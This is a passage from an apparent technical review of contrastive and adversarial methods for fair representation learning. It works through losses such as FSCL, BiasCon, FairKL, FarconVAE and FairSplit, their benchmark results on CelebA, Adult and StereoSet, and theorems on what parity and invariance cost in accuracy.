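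The four-person batch cannot supply this term because it has no other female nurse to serve as a positive for the anchor. If the batch also had one with a similarity of 0.9, the attribute loss among nurses would be −log(6.05/(6.05 + 1.49)) = 0.22, which enters the objective as −0.22. If the male nurse moved just as close to the anchor, the term would fall to −0.69, so training pulls his representation toward the anchor. The term would keep falling if he became closer to the anchor than the other female nurse. With him at 0.9 and her at 0.2, it would be −1.62. Adversarial training rewards an encoder in much the same way for making the adversary confidently wrong.

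In the 2022 experiments, the demographic-parity version consistently did better than the equal-opportunity version, which is surprising because Shen and colleagues measured fairness by gaps in true-positive rates.

The 2021 paper justifies the flipped sign by the link between contrastive losses and mutual information. If minimising the loss increases the information shared within a group, maximising it should reduce that information. However, Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* that losses of this family give a lower bound on mutual information. Reducing a lower bound does not force the mutual information itself to fall. The 2021 paper acknowledges a related limitation, that its method assumes an attacker who uses a linear classifier.

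The method's effect also depends on the number of classes. On all 28 occupations in Bias in Bios, the 2021 method left the gap in true-positive rates almost unchanged (16.8 points, compared with 16.7 for ordinary training). When Shen and colleagues kept only nurses and surgeons, the gap fell from 16.7 to 4.9 points and accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.6%. They suggest that many classes are hard for an optimiser to separate, which leaves each class scattered and makes it harder to mix the genders within it. In the two-occupation test, a linear probe identified gender 85.6% of the time from either the hidden layer or the model's output, so it got no more information about gender from the embedding than from the predicted occupation.

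### Comparing people only within the anchor's group

Park and colleagues change the denominator instead. Their loss, FSCL, keeps everyone of the anchor's class as a positive but compares them only with negatives from the anchor's own group:

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) · Σ over p in P(i) of log [ exp(z_i·z_p/τ) / Σ over n in N(i) of exp(z_i·z_n/τ) ]

N(i) contains the examples with a different class and the same sensitive attribute as the anchor. For the female nurse in the four-person batch, it contains only the female surgeon. The loss is log(4.95/1.49) = 1.20, the same as with the flipped sign, but only because the batch has one person of each kind. With several female surgeons, FSCL would push hardest on the nearest one, whereas the flipped loss would push on all of them equally.

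The larger batch shows why FSCL discourages the encoder from learning gender. Before the encoder represents gender, the loss is −1.00. (It can be negative because the denominator no longer includes the positives.) After similarities to women rise by 0.1 and similarities to men fall by 0.1, the loss rises to −0.96, whereas the same shift lowered the ordinary loss. The nine female nurses and the female surgeon all move closer to the anchor by the same amount, so their changes cancel. The male nurse moves away, which raises the loss.

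FSCL does not correct for unequal group sizes. A larger group supplies more anchors and positives, so it has more weight in the total loss and ends up more tightly clustered. An extended version, FSCL+, averages the loss within each combination of class and group, then adds up the averages. On CelebA, this more than halved the variation between groups in how tightly they cluster.

| Predicting attractiveness, sex as the attribute | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap (points) |
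|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 79.6% | 27.8 |
| Supervised contrastive loss | 80.5% | 30.5 |
| FSCL | 79.1% | 11.5 |
| FSCL+ | 79.1% | 6.5 |

The gap shrank by almost four fifths, while accuracy fell by 1.4 points. When the attribute was age, the gap shrank less, from 21.7 to 12.4 points.

As is usual in contrastive learning, FSCL applies its loss to the output of a small "projection" network on top of the encoder. Park and colleagues then discard the projection and train the classifier on the layer below it. That layer can retain information about sex that the projection filtered out, so a low loss does not guarantee that the classifier's input is free of it.

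### Pulling together people who differ in the attribute

Hong and Yang, in *Unbiased Classification Through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning*, leave the denominator alone and change the positives. In their BiasCon loss, a positive must share the anchor's class and differ from it in the bias attribute:

P(i) = { j : y_j = y_i and b_j ≠ b_i }

Here y is the class and b is the attribute. The rest of the formula is the supervised contrastive loss. In the four-person batch, the loss is still 1.61 because the only positive was already a man.

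The losses differ when the second female nurse, with her similarity of 0.9, joins the batch. The ordinary loss counts her as a positive, while BiasCon leaves her in the denominator, where her share is 45%, compared with 37% for the female surgeon. BiasCon therefore pushes the anchor away from another female nurse harder than from a female surgeon, which hurts a model that has to recognise nurses. So Hong and Yang always add the log loss on the class label, which draws all nurses together again.

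One test of BiasCon used CelebA images selected so that blond hair was common among women and uncommon among men, with sex as the bias attribute. BiasCon raised average accuracy over the combinations of hair colour and sex from 79.0% to 90.0%, and accuracy on the rare combinations from 59.0% to 85.1%. On a second task, detecting heavy makeup, it raised the average only from 76.0% to 77.5%.

### Matching distances

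Barbano and colleagues start from a weakness of all losses that only require positives to be closer than negatives. A model can meet that requirement and still sort by gender inside each class, with female nurses nearest to a female nurse, male nurses a little further off, then female surgeons and finally male surgeons. Their regulariser, FairKL, penalises this ordering directly. For each anchor it collects the distances to positives who share its bias attribute and the distances to positives who do not, and makes the two sets of distances similar. If the first set has mean μ and variance σ², and the second has mean μ′ and variance σ′², the penalty is

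½ · [ (σ² + (μ − μ′)²)/σ′² − log(σ²/σ′²) − 1 ]

The FairKL penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, computed assuming both are normal. It is zero when their means and variances match. The penalty can also apply to negatives. In the four-person batch, the squared distance from the anchor is 0.4 to the female surgeon and 2.0 to the male surgeon, and FairKL would push surgeons of both genders toward the same distance from the anchor.

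The variance is necessary because the average distances can match even when the groups are completely separate. Suppose half the male nurses have the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0) and half have (0.6, −0.8, 0), while half the female nurses have (0.6, 0, 0.8) and half have (0.6, 0, −0.8). The squared distance from any male nurse to other male nurses is 0 or 2.56, with an average of 1.28. The squared distance to every female nurse is exactly 1.28. The averages match, and a logistic regression could not learn to predict gender from these embeddings, but a network that squares the coordinates could predict it for every nurse. The flipped loss of Shen and colleagues would also miss the separation, since the average vectors of male and female nurses are identical. FairKL would detect it because the variance of the squared distances is 1.64 among men and zero between men and women.

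FairKL improved accuracy on Biased-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In the hardest version, each digit appears on its own colour in 99.9% of training images, and the test images break that link. Ordinary training was 11.8% accurate, barely better than guessing. EnD, an earlier regulariser that matches only averages, reached 59.5%. FairKL reached 79.9% when added to the log loss and 90.5% when added to a contrastive loss. The gain was much smaller on a set of face photographs in which most women are young and most men are older, where FairKL with the contrastive loss raised accuracy from 56.9% to 64.8%.

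FairKL still compares only two summary statistics, so it can miss other differences between the groups. More generally, these losses act on similarities between pairs, while a classifier can use any feature of the vector. Under the adversarial measure of Madras and colleagues, a low score for the best possible adversary limits the demographic parity gap of every later classifier, but none of the four contrastive methods has a comparable guarantee.

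### Attribute labels and the make-up of a batch

Contrastive losses can use only the pairs in a batch, and the pairs that matter most for fairness are often the rarest. About one surgeon in seven in Bias in Bios is a woman, so roughly a fifth of batches with ten surgeons would contain no woman, and BiasCon would have no positive for any of the ten.

Hong and Yang therefore choose examples for the batch with a probability inversely proportional to how common their attribute is within their class, up to a cap. Without the cap, each female surgeon would appear almost six times as often as each male surgeon. This sampling may matter as much as the loss. With it, BiasCon scored 94.5% on the hardest version of Biased-MNIST. When Barbano and colleagues ran BiasCon without the oversampling and without randomly altering the images' colours, it scored 15.1%. Because they removed both at once, it is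 unclear how much each contributed to the drop. With a 99% link between digit and colour, where exceptions are ten times as common, BiasCon scored the same with or without the two steps.

All four methods also need labels for the sensitive attribute, though FSCL+ can work with fewer. Park and colleagues kept the sex labels for 5% of the CelebA images, trained a classifier on those images and used its predictions to label the rest. FSCL+ then had an equalized-odds gap of 18.8 points, compared with 6.5 when it had all the labels and 30.5 for the supervised contrastive loss.

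Hong and Yang's SoftCon does not need attribute labels because it uses a second model designed to capture only the bias. For the coloured digits, this is a network that processes one pixel at a time, so it can detect colour but not shape. If this network represents two images of the same digit very differently, they probably have different backgrounds, and SoftCon pulls them together more strongly. SoftCon reached 65.0% on the hardest version of the coloured digits. The approach requires knowing what form the bias takes and building a model that captures little else, which is easier for background colour than for a person's sex.

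Attributes with many values raise another difficulty. Nielsen and Nguyen (2024), in *An Attention-based Framework for Fair Contrastive Learning*, observe that much of this work assumes two groups. The formulas of Shen and Park extend to several groups, but with an attribute such as exact age, a batch may contain nobody who matches the anchor. Nielsen and Nguyen's method, FARE, uses everyone in the batch and gives more weight to negatives whose attribute resembles the anchor's. The weight of person j for anchor i is

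softmax over j of (W_Q·a_i)·(W_K·a_j)/ρ

where a is the attribute, ρ is a temperature, and the matrices W_Q and W_K are learned in training. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. An earlier method fixed in advance how quickly the weight should fall as two people's attributes diverge, whereas FARE learns this from the data.

### Sentence pairs instead of labels

In text, researchers can create pairs by rewriting sentences. *FairFil* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2021) turns "He is good at playing his basketball" into "She is good at playing her basketball" and treats the two sentences as a positive pair, with other sentences in the batch as negatives. The language model stays frozen while a small network, the "fair filter", learns to map its embeddings of both versions to similar outputs. This requires no labels for the author's gender.

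The filter's loss has two parts:

L = −I_NCE + β·I_CLUB

Training raises I_NCE, the contrastive term, which is a lower bound on the information that the two filtered sentences share. It also lowers I_CLUB, which estimates an upper bound on the information that the filtered sentence contains about the gendered word. Lowering an upper bound is a sounder way to remove information than lowering a lower bound, but the estimate is a true upper bound only if another network approximates the relevant probabilities well.

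Cheng and colleagues make the strong assumption that all of the bias comes from explicit words such as "he" and "boy". In Isley and colleagues' admissions data, gender remained predictable after language models had neutralised such words. A filter cannot learn to ignore differences in topic or style from sentence pairs that differ only in their pronouns.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TriCon-Fair*, use three sentences at a time and update the language model itself. Two come from CrowS-Pairs, a collection of sentence pairs that differ only in the demographic group they mention. The more stereotypical sentence is the anchor and the less stereotypical one is the positive. For the negative, a language model writes a variant of the anchor that reinforces the stereotype and changes some other element, such as the person's profession. The loss is

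−log σ((s₊ − 0.5)/0.05) − β·log(1 − σ((s₋ − 0.2)/0.05))

where s₊ and s₋ are the anchor's similarities to the positive and the negative, and σ is the logistic function. The pull fades once s₊ is well above 0.5, and the push fades once s₋ is well below 0.2. In the supervised contrastive loss, positives and negatives share a denominator, so a change in one alters the force on the other. Here the two forces are independent. A standard language-modelling loss, added with equal weight, preserves the model's general ability.

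They tested the method on StereoSet, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotypical continuation to an anti-stereotypical one. The ideal stereotype score is 50. A separate language score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to a meaningless one. A combined score, with a maximum of 100, is high only when the model does well on both.

| | Gender stereotype score, before → after | Language score, before → after | Combined score, before → after |
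|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.3 → 55.7 | 84.2 → 82.9 | 69.0 → 72.1 |
| ALBERT | 59.9 → 56.3 | 89.8 → 86.7 | 73.2 → 76.1 |
| GPT-2 | 62.7 → 55.4 | 91.0 → 90.6 | 69.9 → 77.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 56.3 → 52.5 | not reported → 92.5 | not reported → 90.0 |

Gender stereotyping fell in all four models, but racial stereotyping changed less, from 57.0 to 56.8 in BERT and from 58.9 to 57.3 in GPT-2. According to the paper's text, TriCon-Fair ranks first or second on the combined score for every model, but in the paper's table it ranks third on BERT, behind two earlier methods, MABEL and Self-Debias. On two standard language tasks, accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points, apart from a drop of 1.2 points for ALBERT on sentiment classification.

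The evidence that the third sentence helps is weak. Replacing the triplet loss with a pairwise one raised BERT's gender score from 55.7 to 57.1 but changed the combined score by only 0.1. The full model's results in that experiment also differ slightly from those in the main table.

In the same table, FairFil on BERT has an almost perfect gender score of 50.9 but a language score of 44.9. Choosing at random would give a language score of about 50, so the filtered model has no useful preferences between sentences, stereotypical or otherwise. Cheng and colleagues designed the filter for sentence embeddings, and it may be unsuited to this test. StereoSet also measures only which sentences a model prefers, so a good score does not show that a probe would fail to find gender in the embeddings, or that a classifier built on them would treat men and women alike.

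### Sampling by demographic group in face recognition

*Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, August 2026) applied group-based sampling to a task where each class is one person. A face-recognition system declares a match if the similarity between two photographs exceeds a threshold. It can falsely match two people or miss a match between two photographs of the same person, and the rates of both errors vary between ethnic groups.

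Linghu and colleagues' method, DeSCon, adds a supervised contrastive loss to ArcFace, a standard loss for face recognition. Every batch includes people from each of four ethnic groups, with a pair of photographs of each person. They compared three choices of negatives: everyone else in the batch, only people from the anchor's own group, and only the ten people in that group who most resemble the anchor.

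Restricting negatives to the anchor's group resembles FSCL but affects the representation differently. In FSCL, some positives belong to the other group, so learning the sensitive attribute raises the loss. In face recognition, all of an anchor's positives show the same person and therefore the same ethnicity. Because the negatives now share that ethnicity too, learning it no longer helps to separate positives from negatives, but nothing pulls the groups together. Linghu and colleagues wanted more equal error rates, not to hide ethnicity, and they note that methods that remove demographic information often make recognition worse.

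The table gives results on Racial Faces in the Wild, a test set with equal numbers from each group, for the smaller of two networks. The inequality figures are Gini coefficients, which are 0 if all groups have the same error rate and 1 if all the errors fall on one group.

| | Correct matches accepted | Inequality in false matches | Inequality in missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace alone | 74.1% | 0.64 | 0.135 |
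| With all negatives | 76.1% | 0.70 | 0.115 |
| With same-group negatives | 76.9% | 0.82 | 0.116 |
| With the ten hardest same-group negatives | 74.7% | 0.58 | 0.119 |

All three versions made missed matches more equal across groups. False matches became more equal only in the version with the ten hardest negatives, and became less equal with all negatives or all same-group negatives. Linghu and colleagues explain that false matches come from the few pairs of strangers who look most alike, and that only the version with the hardest negatives concentrates on those pairs.

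However, the false-match figures for this test set are fragile. The reported values are all close to multiples of 1/33, as the formula would produce if the system made only 11 false matches across all four groups. If so, a single false match occurring in a different group would account for the improvement from 0.64 to 0.58, and one to three would account for the rise to 0.82.

Results across the other tests are more persuasive. The version with the hardest negatives reduced inequality in false matches in all nine comparisons, which cover four training set-ups and three test sets. Using all negatives increased it in four, and using all same-group negatives increased it in two. On VGGFace2, Linghu and colleagues compared every photograph with every other from the same ethnic group and gender. The hardest negatives reduced inequality in false matches there from 0.79 to 0.77 with the smaller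 network and from 0.87 to 0.80 with the larger one.

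## How contrastive losses keep sensitive information and types of bias apart

Some methods divide the representation into a sensitive part and a remainder, use a contrastive loss to push the two apart, and predict from the remainder alone. Others use the loss to group embeddings by type of bias, such as gender, race or religion, or to separate stereotypes from their opposites, so that a detector or a correction can handle each one separately.

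### Splitting the representation in two

Oh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fair Representation via Distributional Contrastive Disentanglement*, wanted to avoid the instability of adversarial training. The encoder in their method, FarconVAE, produces two vectors for each person, a sensitive part z_s and a remainder z_x. A decoder reconstructs the input and the sensitive attribute from both, while the classifier receives only z_x. In training, each person has a counterpart with the same label but a different attribute, such as a male nurse for a female nurse. If a prime marks the counterpart's vectors, the contrastive loss is

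L = D(z_x, z_x′) + k(D(z_s, z_s′)) + k(D(z_x, z_s)) + k(D(z_x′, z_s′))

The encoder outputs a normal distribution for each vector rather than a fixed point. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two of these distributions, averaged over both directions, and k converts D into a similarity, either 1/(1 + D) or e^(−D). The loss pulls the two people's remainders together, pushes their sensitive parts apart, and pushes each person's remainder away from that person's sensitive part.

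Suppose each vector is a single number with variance 1, which makes D half the squared distance. The female nurse has a remainder of 1 and a sensitive part of 3, and the male nurse has −1 and −3. With the first version of k, the loss is 2 + 0.05 + 0.33 + 0.33 ≈ 2.72. If both remainders move to 0, the loss falls to 0.42, and the remainder no longer distinguishes the two nurses.

Pushing a person's two parts apart does not by itself remove sensitive information from the remainder. If each remainder were the sensitive part plus 10 (13 for the woman and 7 for the man), it would reveal sex perfectly, yet the last two terms would be only 0.02 each. Only the pull between the remainders penalises this directly. Oh and colleagues add a loss that swaps the nurses' remainders and still requires the decoder to reconstruct the original inputs, which discourages the encoder from storing anything in the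 remainder that differs between the two. If the counterpart is another real person, the two also differ in ways unrelated to sex, and the same losses discourage the encoder from storing those differences in the remainder.

The encoder also takes the true label as an input. That label is unknown at test time, so an ordinary classifier predicts it. Any bias in that classifier can enter the remainder.

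On Adult, a linear probe identified gender from the remainder 67.4% of the time, no better than always answering "man". Oh and colleagues compare this figure with 50% for random guessing. The figures for the six competing methods, 66.0% to 68.9%, are also close to what always answering "man" would achieve.

Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, gives clearer evidence. The task is to recognise the type of bird, and the background is the sensitive attribute. Starting from features that another method had trained to do well on the worst-performing group, FarconVAE reduced a linear probe's accuracy in predicting the background from 86.6% to 51.7%. Accuracy in recognising the type of bird rose from 90.2% to 95.0%.

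Accuracy fell more on text. When Oh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify sentiment, FarconVAE reduced a measure of stereotyped associations in the embeddings from 0.29 to 0.10 but lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 85.5%. They used only linear probes and did not report demographic parity or equalized-odds gaps.

*BATED* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) splits language model embeddings in a similar way without attribute labels for the training data. It uses contrastive learning to train a deliberately biased "teacher" model, which then guides the separation of the biased part from the fair part. Across seven language models and three tasks, the paper reports better fairness and task performance overall than earlier methods.

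### Why distance is not removal

A contrastive loss can increase leakage by moving groups further apart in the embedding space. In an example with equal numbers of men and women, each person has an embedding of two numbers. On the first coordinate, women average 0.5 and men average −0.5, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A probe that answers "woman" whenever this coordinate is positive is right 69% of the time. If a contrastive loss moves the averages to 2 and −2, the same probe is right 98% of the time.

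Discarding the first coordinate solves the problem only if the second contains no information about sex. Suppose the second coordinate represents occupation, with nurses centred on 1 and surgeons on −1. If nine in ten nurses are women and nine in ten surgeons are men, a probe can identify sex from the second coordinate 77% of the time. Class-conditional invariance allows this leakage, but marginal invariance does not.

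Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, measured leakage from each part of a split embedding. Their method does not use a contrastive loss. It assigns every dimension of the embedding either to a "Fair Space", which the classifier uses, or to a "Sensitive Space", which it does not. The training loss is

L = L_task + L_comp + ρ_f·HSIC(Z_f, S) − ρ_s·HSIC(Z_s, S)

HSIC is a measure of statistical dependence that can detect non-linear relationships. Training lowers the dependence between the Fair Space Z_f and the sensitive attribute S, and raises it for the Sensitive Space Z_s. L_comp makes people of the same class more alike in the Fair Space and people of the same group more alike in the Sensitive Space. The score that assigns dimension j is

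b_j = V_group / (V_class + V_group)

where V_class is the dimension's variance within classes and V_group its variance within groups. A dimension with V_class = 1 and V_group = 3 scores 0.75. Scores above 0.5 put a dimension in the Fair Space, because its values follow the class more closely than the group. The method averages the scores over many batches before applying the cut-off.

On CelebA, with attractiveness as the label and sex as the attribute, FairSplit reduced the demographic parity gap from 52.8 to 18.3 points. Average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks positives above negatives, fell from 84.5% to 80.4%. Giving the sensitive information its own part of the embedding helped, since penalising dependence in the whole embedding, without a split, left a gap of 26.6 points. On Adult, the gap fell from 19.4 points to 1.0, and average precision fell from 76.7% to 72.9%.

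The probe results were different. The table shows how accurately the probes identified the attribute from the classifier's input, averaged with equal weight for each group.

| | Guessing | Linear probe, ordinary → FairSplit | Neural-network probe, ordinary → FairSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 50% | 71.7% → 60.5% | 79.1% → 78.5% |
| UTKFace photographs (race, three groups) | 33% | 69.4% → 48.9% | 68.2% → 60.6% |
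| COMPAS criminal records (sex and age, four groups) | 25% | 45.1% → 25.3% | 48.5% → 35.2% |
| CelebA (sex) | 50% | 85.7% → 88.2% | not reported → 94.5% |

On CelebA, sex was slightly easier to predict from the supposedly fair part of the embedding than from the whole of an ordinary embedding, even though the demographic parity gap had shrunk by two thirds. Leakage from both parts of the embedding together rose from 85.7% to 94.8%, as expected from the two-coordinate example. On Adult, a linear probe lost much of its accuracy, but a neural network lost almost none.

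Shkabrii and colleagues state that their method reduces linear dependence but does not remove the attribute. They prove an upper limit on the average difference between groups in the classifier's raw scores, but only for a linear classifier. When they replaced the linear classifier on CelebA with a non-linear one, the demographic parity gap rose from 18.3 to 23.1 points. The neural-network probes also support Chouldechova and Roth's warning about recipients with more powerful models.

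### Separating stereotypes in order to measure them

Leakage is not a problem when an embedding is meant to detect bias. In *IndiCASA*, Santhosh G S, Akshay Govind S and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder to separate stereotypes from their opposites in sentences about Indian society. Ordinary encoders give similar embeddings to a sentence about a family of Dalits (a group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy) in a cramped hut and one about a Dalit family in a mansion, because the sentences share most of their words.

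The dataset has 2,575 sentences, 1,390 stereotypical and 1,185 anti-stereotypical, about caste, religion, gender, disability and socioeconomic status. Language models generated variations on existing sentences, and language experts and social scientists reviewed the results. The contrastive loss treats two stereotypes, or two anti-stereotypes, as a positive pair, and a stereotype and an anti-stereotype as a negative pair. It therefore separates stereotypes from anti-stereotypes, but does not separate types of bias, such as caste and gender, from each other.

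For the selected encoder, the average similarity within the two classes exceeded the similarity between them by 0.016 before training and by 0.445 afterwards, measured on held-out sentences. A classifier on top of the frozen encoder improved less, with its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rising from 0.770 to 0.835. The gain was largest for disability, where F1 rose from 0.614 to 0.766, while the score for caste stayed at 0.859.

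Santhosh G S and colleagues then had seven language models fill in masked sentences, and counted a completion as stereotypical if its embedding was closer to a known stereotype than to a known anti-stereotype. Between 55% and 62% of each model's completions were stereotypical, where 50% would be neutral. This work measures bias in the language models but does not reduce it. Judging by its F1 score, the classifier mislabels roughly one sentence in six, so small differences between models are weak evidence. Some bias scores in the paper's text also differ from those in its results table.

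*HateDebias*, a 2024 paper on hate-speech detection, comes closer to sorting embeddings by type of bias. It extracts a general representation and a bias-specific one from a language model, and trains the second to identify the type of bias in a sentence, using a classification loss rather than a contrastive one. The triplet loss of Lyu and colleagues does not separate types of bias, because its negatives are more stereotypical sentences, not sentences with another type of bias.

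Two searches of preprints posted since June 2024 found no test of whether a loss that pushes types of bias apart improves group fairness. The searches were not exhaustive.

### A separate correction for each attribute

*FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) keeps the attributes apart by giving each its own detector and correction. Each "bias detector" is a small network that uses the output of an intermediate layer to estimate whether an input belongs to the minority group. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the model adds a small learned change to some of its weights (a technique called LoRA) before making its prediction. Other inputs go through the original model.

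A contrastive loss trains the correction:

L = max(0, D(z_a, z_p) − D(z_a, z_n) + m)

The anchor z_a is the representation of a minority example. The positive z_p is the average representation of majority examples with the same label, and the negative z_n is the average for another label. D is the distance between representations, and m is a margin. The correction therefore mixes majority and minority examples within a class, while the detector has to separate them.

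The CelebA experiment reverses the usual roles, with sex as the prediction target and blond hair as the sensitive attribute. Its equalized-odds gap is the average of the true-positive and false-positive gaps.

| | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized-odds gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.8% | 77.9% | 10.6 |
| FairNet, some attribute labels in training | 95.9% | 86.5% | 5.6 |
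| The same, correcting every image | 94.1% | 86.7% | 5.3 |
| The same, without the contrastive loss | 95.8% | 81.2% | 8.5 |
| FairNet, attribute known in training and at test time | 95.9% | 88.2% | 3.8 |

The contrastive loss accounts for much of the improvement in fairness, and the detector prevents the loss of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues derive a condition for when overall accuracy will not fall. If p is the minority's share, it is

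(detector's true-positive rate) / (false-positive rate) ≥ ((1 − p)/p) × (majority's loss / minority's gain)

where the loss and gain are the changes in accuracy if the correction applied to everyone. With a minority of 15%, a loss of 2 points and a gain of 6, the detector must flag minority members at least 1.9 times as often as others. With all the attribute labels available for training, their detector flagged blond people about 24 times as often.

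This design requires the attribute to remain detectable in the model's intermediate layers. When Zhou and colleagues scrambled the detector's training labels until it was nearly useless, the equalized-odds gap returned to 10.3 points. A representation that satisfied marginal invariance would also disable the detector.

FairNet also narrowed the gap on MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, from 12.5 to 4.7 points, with negation words as the attribute. Fairness rules don't normally protect blond hair or negation, so the experiment on HateXplain, a set of social-media posts labelled for hate speech, is more relevant because it involves race and gender. With BERT, a correction for race reduced the racial equalized-odds gap from 20.1 to 11.2 points and left the gender gap almost unchanged (12.9 to 12.6). Adding a correction for gender reduced the racial gap to 9.8 points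 and the gender gap to 8.2, while accuracy stayed at about 80%.

The smaller DistilBERT model had more mixed results. Its gender gap in equalized odds fell from 11.3 to 7.4 points after both corrections, but its gender gap in demographic parity rose from 7.4 to 12.9.

### When several types of bias apply at once

If a contrastive loss pushes types of bias apart, its forces conflict on a text that has more than one type, such as one that stereotypes Black women. Suppose texts with gender bias cluster at (1, 0) and texts with racial bias at (−1, 0). The gender label pulls the text towards (1, 0) and pushes it away from (−1, 0), while the race label does the opposite. If the forces are equal, they cancel, and the text can remain at (0, 1), where its cosine similarity to both clusters is zero. A detector that relies on similarity to a cluster would miss both biases. Giving the text only one label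 would remove the conflict but leave the other bias unlabelled.

The conflict disappears if each type has its own coordinate, with gender bias at (1, 0), racial bias at (0, 1) and both at (1, 1). FairNet's separate detectors work similarly, and when several detect bias, the model adds their corrections or applies them in sequence. But Zhou and colleagues trained each correction for a single attribute and report the gaps for race and gender separately, so the results do not show how the model treats posts about Black women. They leave complex intersectional biases to future work, and Santhosh G S and colleagues say such biases may be missing from their dataset. According to *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025), methods for several unknown biases at once have only recently begun to appear.

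Another option is to treat each combination of attributes as its own group. Shkabrii and colleagues did this with four combinations of sex and age on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The largest demographic parity gap between any two groups fell from 35.2 to 16.8 points, but the largest gap in true-positive rates barely changed (24.9 to 23.8). Young women were the smallest group, with about 260 of the 5,278 defendants (5%), and adding race would divide them further.

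## What theory says about the cost and the guarantees of removal

Adversarial and contrastive penalties are two ways to pursue marginal or class-conditional invariance. Several theorems, which hold for any training method, describe what follows when a representation reaches one of these goals and how much accuracy must be lost to reach it.

### From invariance to fair predictions

Suppose a lender computes every prediction from the representation Z and never uses the group A directly. The share of a group that gets an offer is then

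P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Σ over z of P(Ŷ = 1 | z) · p(z | a)

The first factor is the same for every group because the lender sees only z. Under marginal invariance p(z | a) = p(z), so the second factor is the same too, and every group gets offers at the same rate. This is demographic parity. Among people with the same true label, the calculation becomes

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = Σ over z of P(Ŷ = 1 | z) · p(z | y, a)

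Class-conditional invariance makes p(z | y, a) the same for every group, so true-positive and false-positive rates match. This is equalized odds.

These proofs use only the distribution of the representation, so they cannot show whether an adversary or a contrastive loss gets closer to invariance. They do show that comparisons need care, because training an adversary on all the data targets marginal invariance, while contrastive losses such as FSCL and BiasCon mix groups within a class. If one approach loses more accuracy than the other, the reason may be its goal rather than its method.

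Predictions can be fair without invariance. Parikh and colleagues point out that parity at one threshold requires only that the same share of each group score above it, whereas marginal invariance makes the whole distribution of scores identical across groups. A lender who wants parity can therefore enforce it directly and keep more information. In *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning*, McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2019) call the extra loss from cleaning the data first the "cost of mistrust". Cleaning restricts honest and dishonest users alike, so it is worthwhile only if some users may be dishonest.

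In practice, invariance is approximate. *Provably Fair Representations* gives one limit on later parity gaps that is equivalent to Madras and colleagues' adversary score, and another based on how uncertain the group remains once the representation is known. Under the second limit, even a little mutual information between the representation and the group allows a large parity gap. With two equally large groups, where full uncertainty is 1 bit, 0.1 bits of mutual information allows a gap of up to 37 percentage points, and 0.01 bits allows up to 12.

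A small gap can also occur with a large ratio. If a classifier makes offers to 1% of one group and nobody in the other, the gap is only 1 point, but this would be a severe disparity under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "80 percent rule", which is based on ratios. If the groups are equally large, a ratio of at least 80% is guaranteed for every later classifier only if no vector makes membership in either group more than 56% likely.

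### The price of parity when base rates differ

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower limit on the errors of any classifier that satisfies demographic parity. (Parikh and colleagues credit McNamara and colleagues with it as well.) Let π₀ and π₁ be the two groups' base rates, r₀ and r₁ the shares predicted positive, and e₀ and e₁ the error rates. Each wrong prediction adds or removes one positive, and each correct prediction leaves the count unchanged, so

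|π₀ − r₀| ≤ e₀ and |π₁ − r₁| ≤ e₁

Under parity r₀ = r₁, and the two errors together must cover the distance between the base rates:

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

With base rates of 30% and 10%, the errors sum to at least 20 points:

| Share of each group predicted positive | Lowest error, group with base rate 30% | Lowest error, group with base rate 10% | Sum (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0% | 20 |
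| 20% | 10% | 10% | 20 |
| 30% | 0% | 20% | 20 |
| 40% | 10% | 30% | 40 |

At least one group must have an error rate of 10% or more, but the bound does not determine which. It also does not limit overall accuracy by much when one group is small. If the group with the lower base rate makes up 5% of the population, a classifier could put all 20 points of error on that group and still be 99% accurate overall. Training for overall accuracy under a parity constraint would favour this solution.

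The bound is zero when the base rates are equal. Removal may still reduce accuracy, since an encoder can discard useful information along with the attribute. At the other extreme, if the label is group membership, the errors must sum to 100 points.

When parity is only approximate, the minimum falls by the size of the remaining gap:

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁| − |r₀ − r₁|

If two groups have base rates of 30% and 10% and the parity gap is 5 points, their error rates sum to at least 15 points. With a gap of 20 points, the lower bound must be zero, because a perfect classifier has that gap.

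The bound also holds if the best possible adversary's score replaces the parity gap, but it is then much weaker for the representations that training usually produces. If a probe reaches a balanced accuracy of 60%, that score is at least 0.2, and the bound no longer limits the error rates when the base rates are 30% and 10%. The base rates on Adult also differ by about 20 points, and the neural-network probe did far better than 60% on FairSplit's representation, so this version of the bound places no limit on classifiers built on that representation. The parity-gap version still limits FairSplit's own classifier, which has a gap of only 1 point, so its error rates for men and women must sum to at least about 19 points.

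Zhao and Gordon tested their theory on the Adult dataset, varying the adversary's weight. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. The last column applies the approximate bound to their results.

| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors (points) | Parity gap (points) | Minimum sum (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5 | 18.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8 | 19.0 | 0.7 |
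| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 2.8 | 16.9 |

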